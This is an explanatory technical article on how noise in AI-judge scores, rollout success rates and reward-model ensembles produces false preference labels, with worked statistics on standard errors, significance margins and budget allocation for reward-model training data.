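# Turning noisy reward estimates into preference labels for reward-model training

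## Why a higher measured reward does not always mean a better response

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use reward models when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They usually train the reward model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is preferred. They then use its scores to train the language model or to choose among its outputs.

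Preference labels can come from people or from a program. The program measures a reward for each response, for instance by averaging several scores from an AI judge, and labels the response with the higher average as better. Each average is only an estimate, so measuring again would give slightly different numbers and might reverse the order if the responses are close in quality. Some labels will therefore be false preferences, which name the response with the lower true reward as better. The number of false preferences depends on the size of the measurement error relative to the true difference between the responses.

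### From labelled pairs to scores

The standard link between pairs and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for rating competitors from the results of their matches. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first wins the comparison is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Only the reward gap r₁ − r₂ matters, so adding five points to both rewards changes nothing. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

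During training, the developer knows the labels but not the rewards, and so adjusts the network until its scores make the observed labels probable. For one pair, the loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)). It equals 0.69 when the model scores both responses the same, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Each training step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the opposite order. A false preference therefore has the strongest effect when the model had confidently ranked the pair correctly.

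Other labels on the same response will rarely correct a wrong preference label, because each response in a typical reward-modelling dataset appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 language models had been compared more than 1.7 million times. The reward model has to generalise from the features of similar responses, so the effect of a wrong label is corrected only if enough similar pairs are labelled correctly.

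Sun and colleagues also list the assumptions a developer makes by using the Bradley–Terry model on human labels. Every response has a fixed true reward. Each annotator perceives that reward plus a personal bias and picks the response with the higher perceived reward. The difference between the annotator's biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, the same for every prompt and pair. If the difference follows a standard normal distribution instead, the probability that the annotator prefers the first response is Φ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards of the first and second responses. Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16.

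This normal-error version is the older of the two. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed it in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, to place stimuli on a scale using the proportion of times observers judged one greater than another. The complete form of the law, which he restated in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, lets each stimulus have its own error spread and lets the two errors be correlated. After rescaling, the logistic and normal curves differ by no more than about one percentage point, and Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic curve's popularity to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. The assumption of equal noise in every pair is harder to justify. When a program makes labels from measured rewards, some responses are much harder to measure than others, so the same true gap can produce a nearly certain label in one pair and a nearly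 random one in another.

### Where reward estimates come from

**AI judges.** A language model that acts as a judge usually samples its answer at random, so it can score the same response differently even when its instructions stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested this by having a judge score 312 outputs, eight attempts at each of 39 tables, three times each. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the outputs, but the largest gap between an output's highest and lowest scores was 25 points. The same attempts came out on top in all three rounds for only 41% of the tables.

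Judges were also inconsistent in other tests. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most self-consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, but it gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten scores per response and found that at least one in five differed from the most common score. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, so ties were frequent and measured gaps were small enough that modest noise could reorder a pair.

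When the response is one step in a longer task, a developer can have the system finish the task many times from that step and count the successes. Each of these simulated continuations is called a rollout. *PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for agents that search the web for answers. It runs a number of rollouts from each of two candidate steps and labels the step with the higher mean accuracy in its final answers as the winner. These means vary by chance from one set of rollouts to another, so *PRInTS* gives less weight to pairs with a small gap, which may reflect noise. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) likewise ranks two actions by their mean success. It drops differences below a preset size and gives less weight to those based on few rollouts.

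**Ensembles of reward models.** A developer may train several reward models and average their scores. The models differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, and sometimes the data itself. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models learned from the same flawed examples.

A person's ratings drift with attention and mood, and people differ in taste and strictness. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses real-time numerical feedback from people watching an agent act. It converts each evaluator's feedback into preference pairs and trains a separate reward model for each evaluator, so it doesn't compare a strict person's scores with a lenient person's.

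### Random error and systematic error

All four cases fit one equation:

measured reward = true reward + random error + systematic error.

Random error changes from one measurement to the next, and averaging n independent measurements reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √n. Systematic error is the same in every measurement, so averaging does not reduce it. The equation also assumes that each prompt and response has a fixed true reward. That is easy to accept when the reward is the success rate of rollouts, but it is a modelling choice when the reward is the quality of a poem.

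Subtracting one response's equation from the other's gives the measured gap, and any systematic error that both responses share cancels out. For example, a judge that scores everything ten points too high leaves the gap unchanged. But if the judge overrates long answers, the gap shifts in favor of the longer response whenever the two differ in length.

Which errors count as random depends on what is repeated. If one annotator rates a response five times, the effect of that annotator's taste is systematic. If five annotators drawn from a large pool each rate it once, taste varies between ratings and mostly averages out. Similarly, repeated calls to an AI judge with one prompt reveal only sampling randomness, while calls with several prompts or several judges also reveal part of the error that had looked systematic.

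Consistent scores can still be biased. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small and now dated models, score responses to 29 questions 50 times. It attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to the judges' randomness and the other 55.3% to differences in quality. The 44.7% figure is solid for those judges, but 55.3% is an upper limit on the share due to quality, because repeated scoring can't distinguish a bias that recurs in all 50 rounds from a difference in quality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) scores each response three times with each of two local judges, and reports each judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with human raters.

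### The chance of a false preference

Suppose the first response in a pair is truly better, by a gap D > 0, and that systematic error cancels for now. The measured gap is then D + E, where E is the difference between the two random errors. Let E be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. This s is the standard error of the gap, meaning the standard deviation of the measured gap over repetitions of the whole measurement. In practice, a developer has to estimate s from the data.

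The label is false when the measured gap comes out negative, which happens when E < −D. Dividing both sides by s turns E into a standard normal variable, so

P(false preference) = P(E/s < −D/s) = Φ(−D/s).

The units of the reward scale have gone. What counts is how many standard errors the true gap spans.

| True gap D, in standard errors | Chance of a false preference |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.1% |
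| 0.5 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

Suppose one step leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, and each gets eight rollouts. The true gap is 0.10. A success rate p measured over n rollouts has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.24/8 + 0.25/8), or about 0.25. The formula then gives Φ(−0.40), or about a 34% chance that the worse step measures higher. By exact calculation, the worse step is strictly ahead in 25% of cases and tied in 18%, which gives about 35% if ties are settled by a coin toss. The normal approximation therefore works well even at eight rollouts. It fits single scores from an AI judge less well. In the table-recognition test, most repeated scores were identical and a few were far apart, so their distribution was nothing like a bell curve, though averages over many scores come closer to one.

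If systematic error shifts the measured gap by a net B, the chance of a wrong label becomes Φ(−(D + B)/s), where D is the true gap and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the measured gap. When B is negative and larger in size than D, more averaging makes the wrong label more likely, because it shrinks s but doesn't change B.

### A running example

True gaps vary in size across a real dataset. Suppose that the true gaps in a large set of pairs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each measured gap is the true gap plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the developer gives every pair a hard label that marks the response with the higher measured reward as better, one label in four will be a false preference.

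Plotting each pair as a point, with its true gap D on the horizontal axis and its error E on the vertical axis, shows where the 25% comes from. D and E are independent standard normal variables, so the points are equally dense in every direction from the centre, and the share of points in any wedge from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 360°. A label is false when D and D + E have opposite signs. For positive D, that means E < −D, which is the 45° wedge between the downward vertical axis and the line E = −D. Negative D gives a matching wedge on the opposite side, so the two wedges cover 90° of the 360°, or a quarter of the points. Averaging Φ(−D/s) over all the positive gaps gives the same answer.

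For other noise levels, the share of false preferences is arctan(s/τ)/π, where s is the standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps. Halving the standard error to 0.5 takes four times as many measurements and lowers the share from 25% to 14.8%. Doubling it to 2 raises the share to 35.2%. Because the share depends only on the ratio s/τ, a developer can reduce false preferences as much by comparing responses that differ more in true reward as by measuring more precisely. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion for human annotators with logistic noise. They calculate that the share of correct labels rises from about 67% to 84% when the product of reward variance and squared annotator sensitivity grows tenfold.

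The noise level in the example is plausible. Error makes up half the variance of its measured gaps, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that error makes up 44.7% of the variance of single scores. However, that figure covers responses to different questions, so it is weak evidence about two responses to the same question.

Mistakes are also more common when the true gap is small. Pairs with a true gap smaller than 0.5 make up 38% of the set but produce 62% of the false preferences, while pairs with a true gap larger than 1 make up 32% and produce 10%. Developers can't use the true gap to decide which labels to distrust, because they see only the measured gap, which can be large by luck even when two responses are nearly equal.

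### Significance tests before labelling: a precedent from 2003

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards, met this problem two decades ago. *Reinforcement Learning as Classification* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2003) proposed learning a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) by training a classifier, with states as the examples and actions as the labels. To produce the labels, the algorithm simulated every action in each sampled state, followed the current policy from there, and averaged the total reward over many such rollouts. The classifier trained on the results became the new policy, and the cycle repeated. Later authors call the method rollout classification policy iteration.

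In *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*, a companion paper, Lagoudakis and Parr describe using two-sample t-tests to check whether the action with the highest average was clearly better than the rest. These tests compare the difference between two averages with its standard error. An action that clearly beat the rest became a positive example, and the others became negative ones. If no action clearly won, the clearly bad ones still became negative examples. A state in which all actions seemed equally good supplied no examples. With prompts in place of states and responses in place of actions, this is a rule for labelling only those pairs whose measured gap is large relative to its standard error. The method worked on the problems they tried. With about 200 states, for example, the algorithm learned to balance a simulated pendulum in one or two iterations.

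Giving every state the same number of rollouts wasted computation. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis, 2008) reports that most of the computation went to states where the actions differed too little to tell apart, and that more was wasted on states where the best action was obvious early. The paper's method keeps a pool of states, chooses one at a time for another round of rollouts, and removes a state as soon as its best action is clear. The most successful selection rule favoured states with a large measured gap between actions or few rollouts so far.

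They also replaced the t-test, which they called flawed because it assumes normal errors. Their condition for accepting a label, based on Hoeffding's inequality, requires only that the difference in returns stay within a known range of width R. With c rollouts per action, A actions and a tolerated error probability δ, the measured gap between the best action and the runner-up must reach

√( R² · ln((A − 1)/δ) / (2c) ).

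The new version needed up to ten times fewer rollouts to produce policies of the same quality, both on the pendulum and on a second task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis also used the new test in the old algorithm, so the saving came from how the new version allocated rollouts, not from the change of test. Two of their observations count against very strict filtering. Good policies often emerged even with δ as high as 0.5, perhaps because the classifier smoothed over wrong labels. The number of labelled states mattered more, because no method found a good policy with fewer than a certain minimum.

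Gabillon, Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh (2010), in *Rollout Allocation Strategies for Classification-based Policy Iteration*, also varied the allocation among actions within a state. Their procedure divides the rollouts into phases and drops the action with the lowest average after each phase, so that later rollouts go only to the remaining actions. To isolate the effect of allocation, they left out the confidence test and labelled every state. Training labels became more accurate for the same number of rollouts, and in the car task the final policy reached the goal up to 70 steps sooner. The advantage grew with the number of actions but disappeared when rollouts were either very scarce or plentiful. With only two responses per prompt, the procedure reduces to an even split because neither response can be dropped before the end, so a developer who labels pairs can save measurements mainly by moving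 them from one pair to another.

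## Measuring the uncertainty of a reward gap

The chance of a false preference depends on the standard error of the gap, and a developer has to estimate it from the same few scores that produced the gap. The estimate depends on how the developer collected the scores, and it is unreliable when there are only two or three scores per response.

### Independent scores

Suppose an AI judge scores response A n_A times and response B n_B times, each time in a separate call. Let s_A² be the sample variance of A's scores, which is the sum of their squared distances from their mean, divided by n_A − 1. Define s_B² the same way for B. The variance of A's mean is then about s_A²/n_A. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent, the variances of the two means add up, so the standard error of the gap is

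SE = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

For example, let A's scores be 7, 8, 6 and 8, and B's scores 6, 7, 7 and 5. The means are 7.25 and 6.25, so the measured gap is 1.0. Both sets have a sample variance of 0.917, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.917/4 + 0.917/4) ≈ 0.68. The gap divided by its standard error is the t value, here 1.48. A scaled margin requires the gap to exceed k standard errors, so this pair passes at k = 1 and fails at k = 2.

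The standard deviation of A's scores, 0.96, measures how much individual scores vary. It stays about the same as the developer collects more scores, whereas the standard error shrinks.

### Scores that share conditions

Often something affects both responses at once. A judge that scores A and B in the same call may be strict in that call and lenient in the next. A simulated user who tries out both responses may be patient or impatient. The errors of A and B then move together, and the general formula needs a covariance term:

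SE = √(Var(mean A) + Var(mean B) − 2 Cov(mean A, mean B)).

A developer rarely has to estimate the covariance directly. If each of n rounds produces one score for A and one for B under shared conditions, the developer can subtract B's score from A's in each round. The mean of these n differences is the measured gap, and its standard error is s_d/√n, where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. Anything that shifts both scores in a round by the same amount cancels in the subtraction.

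Suppose the same eight scores had instead come from four calls that each scored both responses, with (A, B) scores of (7, 7), (8, 7), (6, 5) and (8, 6). The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the gap is still 1.0, but the standard error drops from 0.68 to 0.41 and the t value rises to 2.45. If both responses have the same score variance and their errors have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

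The paired formula is correct only when the two scores in a round share the same conditions and the conditions are sampled anew for each round. If the same simulated user rates both responses in every round, that user's taste becomes a systematic error. If four users each give three scores per response, the developer should average within each user first, which leaves four independent differences rather than twelve.

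Pairing can also make the gap less precise. A judge that sees both responses together may exaggerate the contrast, raising one score as it lowers the other. The covariance between the scores is then negative, so the formula for independent scores gives a standard error that is too small.

Sharing a random seed works well in a simulator, where both candidate actions can face the same sequence of events. It helps less with a language model, because once two texts differ, the same random numbers select different words. In image generation, the randomness can be shared explicitly. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on noisy versions of images and adds the same noise to both images in a pair. It uses Thurstone's formula for the preference probability, Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where r₁ and r₂ are the model's rewards and σ₁² and σ₂² are the error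 variances. The formula has no covariance term, so it treats the two errors as independent.

Scores from separate calls have no natural pairing, so matching them by their position in a list gives an arbitrary standard error. In the original example, the listed order gives differences of 1, 1, −1 and 3 and a standard error of 0.82. Reordering B's scores as 6, 7, 5 and 7 makes every difference 1 and the standard error zero.

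### Too few scores for a stable variance

Two to four scores per response are enough to estimate the mean roughly, but too few to estimate the variance reliably. With normal errors, a sample variance from n scores has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)), which is 141% for two scores and 82% for four. In the example, the estimated standard error is 0.68, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 1.49, even if the developer assumes both responses are equally noisy.

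A pair can pass the margin because its gap is large or because its standard error happens to be underestimated. The t distribution accounts for the second possibility. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which are 2(n − 1) for two equally noisy responses with n independent scores each, and n − 1 for n paired differences. The table shows how often a pair with no true gap would have a measured gap of more than two estimated standard errors in either direction, and the t value that would keep that chance at 5%.

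| Independent scores per response | Chance of passing k = 2 with no true gap | t value needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.4% | 4.30 |
| 3 | 11.6% | 2.78 |
| 4 | 9.2% | 2.45 |
| 8 | 6.5% | 2.14 |
| Variance known exactly | 4.6% | 1.96 |

A developer who uses the normal threshold of 1.96 with two scores per response will therefore accept about four times as many such pairs as intended. Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom. The paired example above has a t value of 2.45, which is below the 5% threshold of 3.18 for three degrees of freedom.

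If a judge gives A four 8s and B four 7s, both sample variances are zero, so the estimated standard error is zero and the pair passes at any k. But four identical scores are weak evidence that the judge is noiseless. A judge that gives A an 8 only 47% of the time will still give it four 8s about one time in twenty. Identical scores are also common. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, more than two-thirds of the variance estimates, each based on three scores, would have been zero. Yet an output's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.58 points on average, and by 10 points or more for about one output in twenty.

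Success rates from rollouts have the same problem, since eight successes out of eight give an estimated variance of p(1 − p)/8 = 0. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before estimating p. For that response, the variance calculation then uses p = 0.9, which gives a standard error of 0.11.

**Pooling.** The usual remedy for unstable variances is to borrow information from other responses. If single scores are about equally noisy throughout the dataset, the developer can combine all the sample variances into one,

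s_pool² = Σ(n_i − 1)s_i² / Σ(n_i − 1),

where the sums run over all responses, and use s_pool √(1/n_A + 1/n_B) as the standard error of every gap. With 500 pairs and two scores per response, the pooled estimate has 1,000 degrees of freedom, so the normal and t thresholds are practically the same and zero variances stop being a problem. For paired measurements, the developer should pool the variances of the differences.

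Pooling can change whether a pair passes the threshold. In the running example, a pooled variance of 0.36 would lower the standard error from 0.68 to 0.42 and raise the t value from 1.48 to 2.36, so the pair would pass at k = 2. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether A and B are as easy to score as the average response.

When noise differs between pairs, a pooled standard deviation is too small for the noisy pairs and too large for the quiet ones. Suppose half the pairs have single-score standard deviations of 0.3 and half have 0.9. The pooled value is 0.67. With a threshold of k = 2 standard errors, a noisy pair with no true gap passes about 14% of the time, while a quiet pair needs a gap of 4.5 of its own standard errors to pass. Pooling within groups, such as coding questions or factual questions, reduces the problem if noise depends mostly on the type of task.

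The developer can also pull each pair's variance part of the way towards the pooled one, which statisticians call empirical Bayes shrinkage. If a pair's own variance s² has d degrees of freedom, the developer gives the pooled variance a weight of d₀ degrees of freedom and uses (d₀s_pool² + ds²)/(d₀ + d). Statisticians choose a large d₀ when the sample variances differ no more than chance would predict and a small one when they differ a lot. In the running example, with d₀ = 6, the standard error becomes 0.56 and the t value 1.77.

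### Coarse rating scales

Even a perfectly estimated variance does not capture differences that the scale cannot express. A judge that always gives A an 8 and B a 7 may be rounding 7.6 and 7.4, or 8.4 and 6.6. Collecting more scores will not help, because each one is rounded the same way. Some randomness is useful because, if a judge gives a response sometimes a 7 and sometimes an 8, the proportion of 8s indicates roughly where the response lies between them.

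*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* shows that a coarse scale can hide differences between responses. Twelve judges scored pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts for which GPT-4 had already picked a winner. On a five-point scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored GPT-4's choice higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two responses in 42.5%. A ten-point scale cut its ties to 27.1%. InternLM2.5, the judge with the most ties on the five-point scale, went from 69% to 34%.

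The paper's preferred remedy is to read the judge's probabilities directly. The judge answers with only a number, and the developer multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results. In principle this gives the average that endless repeated sampling would produce. Pairwise accuracy was up to five percentage points better than with ordinary ten-point scores, even though the comparison broke ties in the ordinary scores at random. The method requires access to the probabilities, which some providers do not offer, and it rules out written reasoning before the score. Repeating the calculation would also give the same score by construction, so the zero variance gives no information about the remaining errors.

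### Why ensemble spread is not a standard error

A trained reward model usually returns the same number each time it scores the same response, so developers may estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their scores differ. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models gave clearly different scores to the same factual answer about who created Superman. The paper uses the mean of the ten scores as the reward and their sample variance as its uncertainty.

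That variance reflects randomness in training. It does not measure how much a reward would change if someone collected the preference data again, because all ten models learned from the same labels. Suppose the models' shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the error specific to each model has a standard deviation of 0.8. The usual formula gives the mean of ten models a standard error of 0.8/√10, or 0.25. The actual standard deviation of the mean's error is √(0.5² + 0.8²/10), or 0.56, and adding models cannot bring it below 0.5.

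A second difficulty is that the Bradley–Terry model determines only reward gaps, so scores from different models can differ by constant offsets that have no effect on which response is better. These offsets add to the spread of single scores. To avoid this, the developer should compute the gap within each model and then measure the spread of the gaps, which is the paired calculation again. Banerjee and colleagues' theory instead treats the errors on different responses as independent.

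Their experiments also used a second kind of uncertainty. They asked a language model for a lower and an upper score, with a wide interval when people would probably disagree, and converted the width w into a variance of w²/12. This variance estimates how much people's tastes differ, and repeating the measurement might produce nearly the same interval. Either kind of uncertainty can help flag doubtful pairs, but "two standard errors" has its usual meaning only when the standard error estimates how much the measured gap would vary if the measurement were repeated. A developer using an ensemble would have to check against trusted labels how often a gap of a given size is wrong.

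### How much AI judges vary

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports the most detailed repeatability experiment so far. Besides scoring single responses, each of its two judges compared the two responses to each of 29 questions 50 times. The flip rate, the share of the 50 verdicts that differed from the most common one, averaged 13.6%. It was about 3% for 14 of the questions and about 24% for the other 15. Some of the flips may reflect position bias, because the experiment randomised the order of the two responses.

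A single vote matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time. On average, it took three votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. The 15 harder questions needed 15 votes for 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%. These numbers come from few questions and a single provider's judges. The author also deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and verdicts on clearer pairs would flip less often. The votes were compared with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

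The same experiment shows that close pairs need many scores per response. A single score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale, while the gap between the two mean scores averaged 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. With n scores per response, a gap D equals two standard errors when n = 8σ²/D², where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. A gap of 0.36 would therefore require about 22 scores per response, and a gap of 0.19 about 80.

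*Rating Roulette* tested three open-weight judges, running each three times on the same material. It measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8. The judges' alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 on MT-Bench, and 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 when they only had to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source. On this summary task, taking a majority vote over three runs improved agreement with human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Switching off random sampling made the judges repeatable but no more accurate than one sampled run.

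A judge can still give different verdicts on repeated runs when its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is set to zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, setting the temperature to zero lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Small numerical differences in how providers run their models probably cause the remaining flips.

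**The gain from averaging.** Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested newer judges on 1,753 questions with four responses each, only one of them correct. A judge succeeded if it scored the correct response strictly higher than the other three. Averaging eight scores, instead of using one, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72.3% to 82.7%. The first three scores provided about 70% of the gain. Smaller models gained more, up to 19 points for GPT-5.4 nano.

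Much of this improvement may come from breaking ties, which the test counted as failures and which fell from 20.4% to 4.5% for GPT-5.4. Picking at random among tied responses could have raised the single-score result by as much as ten points. Averaging therefore gives a developer many more usable pairs, but the experiment does not show that it corrects equally many wrong orderings. Score variance also predicted mistakes poorly, with an AUC of about 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the judges' mistakes did not show up as variation in their repeated scores.

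**Newer judges.** Recent models appear to give the same judgment more often when asked again, at least on tasks with clear criteria. *ListQA* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B mark 9,045 factual answers from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of answers received the same mark every time. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) repeated earlier requests and found changed scores on 7 of 1,152 items for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. These counts are only a rough indication, because the 1,152 items may include some that were judged only once, and the form of the request had also changed.

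Scores for more open-ended material are still noticeably noisy. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 plans for a spacecraft-trajectory competition five times each. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of score variance that comes from differences between plans, was 0.75 for a single score (95% interval 0.59 to 0.87) and 0.94 for the mean of five. The 0.94 follows from the 0.75 by the formula 5ρ/(1 + 4ρ), where ρ is the single-score correlation, so it is not separate evidence that averaging works. The correlation depends on how much the 20 plans differed, and two responses to one prompt may differ much less.

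*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how scores vary across exact repeats and rewordings. The study produced 55 versions of each of 60 group travel plans, changing the presentation but not the content, and scored everything at temperature zero. Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores on exact repeats, but its scores for reworded versions of one plan had a variance of up to 1.72. Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash varied even on exact repeats. Only repeating the same request would therefore give Gemini's reward gaps a standard error of zero. Scoring several rewordings of each response would include the error caused by presentation in the estimate, and averaging the scores would remove some of it.

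### Dividing a fixed number of judge calls

Some responses are much harder to score than others, so giving each the same number of calls wastes some calls. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) look for the allocation that minimises the largest error in any response's mean score. If the score variances σ_i² are known, their algorithm, ROBIN, gives the next call to the response with the largest σ_i²/n_i, where n_i is the number of calls it has had so far. After B calls, response i has received a share of about σ_i²/Σσ_j² of the calls, and all the means are about equally precise.

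With K responses, independent and unbiased scores, and errors with no heavier tails than normal ones, the largest error is at most

√(2 ln(2K/δ) · Σσ_i² / B)

with probability at least 1 − δ. (The theorem as printed omits the 2, but the proof includes it.) The same argument for an even division replaces Σσ_i² with K times the largest variance, so the method helps most when a few responses are much noisier than the rest.

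The variances are unknown in practice, so a second algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, first scores every response t₀ times and then applies the same rule with a cautious upper estimate of each variance. Its guarantee has the same form, with a larger constant and logarithm. The authors tested it on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, by drawing from 30 stored scores per response. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.27. Dividing the calls evenly gave a largest error of 0.41 after 50,000 calls and 0.29 after 100,000. The authors conclude that ROBIN-HOOD roughly halves the number of calls needed. With 50,000 calls, its error was lower than that of even division with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and attribute, and up to 0.06 points higher in the others.

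These budgets are far larger than most labelling projects could support. The experiment used about 20 calls per response before it began to adapt, and the guarantee assumes nearly 400 per response with the same settings. A developer who plans four calls per response cannot use the method as tested, but could run a small pilot to estimate the noise for each type of task and assign calls by type.

Near-zero variances also cause trouble here, because a response whose first scores all agree gets an estimated variance of zero and no further calls. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, solve this by adding a positive constant τ to every estimated standard deviation. The constant shrinks as the number of pilot scores grows, but for 1,000 responses, one judge, a ten-point scale, 20 pilot scores and δ = 0.05, their formula still gives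 τ = 9.8. That is more than twice the largest standard deviation possible on that scale, so the calls would be divided almost evenly among the responses.

Lee and colleagues mainly study how to use several judges with different prices. They assume that all the judges give unbiased estimates of the same true score, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. The best choice for each response is the single judge with the lowest product of price and variance, so a judge that costs a tenth as much is worth using until its variance is ten times as high. Each response's share of the budget is proportional to that product raised to the power p/(p + 2), where p sets how strongly large errors count. Minimising the largest error corresponds to infinite p and gives Saha and colleagues' rule. Minimising the sum of squared errors corresponds to p = 2 and, at equal prices, makes the number of calls proportional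 to the standard deviation. Lee and colleagues prove that their algorithm's error approaches that of the best division of the budget as the budget grows, and that no other method can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

The choice of p affects how precisely a pair's reward gap is estimated. The variance of a gap between independent means is the sum of the two means' variances, so the best way to divide calls within a pair is in proportion to the standard deviations of the scores. For example, if A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, B's have one of 0.3, and there are eight calls, then six for A and two for B give a standard error of 0.42, while four each give 0.47. Dividing the calls in proportion to the variances, as ROBIN does, is best for the least certain single score, but for the gap it always gives the same standard error as an even split.

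A preference label depends only on the sign of the reward gap, so a more precise estimate helps only if it could change that sign. For a true gap D to equal two standard errors, each response needs 4(σ_A² + σ_B²)/D² scores, where σ_A and σ_B are the single-score standard deviations. A pair with standard deviations of 1.2 and a gap of 3 needs only two scores per response, while a pair with standard deviations of 0.6 and a gap of 0.2 needs 72. Yet ROBIN would give the first pair four times as many calls as the second because its scores are noisier.

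Among pairs that have had the same number of calls, one more call reduces the chance of a false preference most when the true gap is about one standard error, so the closest pairs should not necessarily get the most calls. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis similarly found with rollouts that measurements are wasted both on cases too close to tell apart and on cases that are already clear. Because the developer sees only the noisy measured gap, a rule that keeps sampling until a pair looks clear needs a stricter test than a rule that uses a fixed number of scores.

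## Setting the margin and deciding which pairs get a label

Suppose the developer has finished scoring and has two numbers for each pair: the measured gap M, which is the mean score of response A minus that of response B, and its standard error s. The developer picks a multiple k and applies the same rule to every pair:

1. Compute the scaled margin, k × s.
2. If M is greater than ks, label A as preferred.
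3. If M is less than −ks, label B as preferred.
4. If M lies between −ks and ks, treat the pair as insignificant and give it no hard label.

With k = 0, every pair gets a label except exact ties. A larger k gives fewer labels and makes each one more reliable.

### Fixed and scaled margins

A fixed margin applies one threshold to every measured gap, whatever the noise. Suppose a judge uses a ten-point scale and A leads by 1.0 in two different pairs. In the first pair, the responses answer a factual question and the gap has a standard error of 0.4. In the second, the responses are essays and the gap has a standard error of 0.9. At k = 2, the scaled margin is 0.8 for the factual pair and 1.8 for the essay pair, so only the factual pair gets a label. A fixed margin would either accept both pairs or reject both, because their measured gaps are identical. If true gaps in the dataset have a standard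 deviation of 1, the label on the factual pair has about a 1% chance of being false, and a label on the essay pair would have about a 20% chance, by a formula derived below.

Fixed margins also discard pairs whose reward gaps are small but well measured. A gap of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 is five standard errors from zero, but it falls short of a fixed margin of 0.8.

According to Saha and colleagues, a judge's noise varies with the complexity of the query, the ambiguity of the answer and how subjective the evaluation is. The standard error is therefore likely to differ between pairs. If it were the same for every pair, the two kinds of margin would be the same rule.

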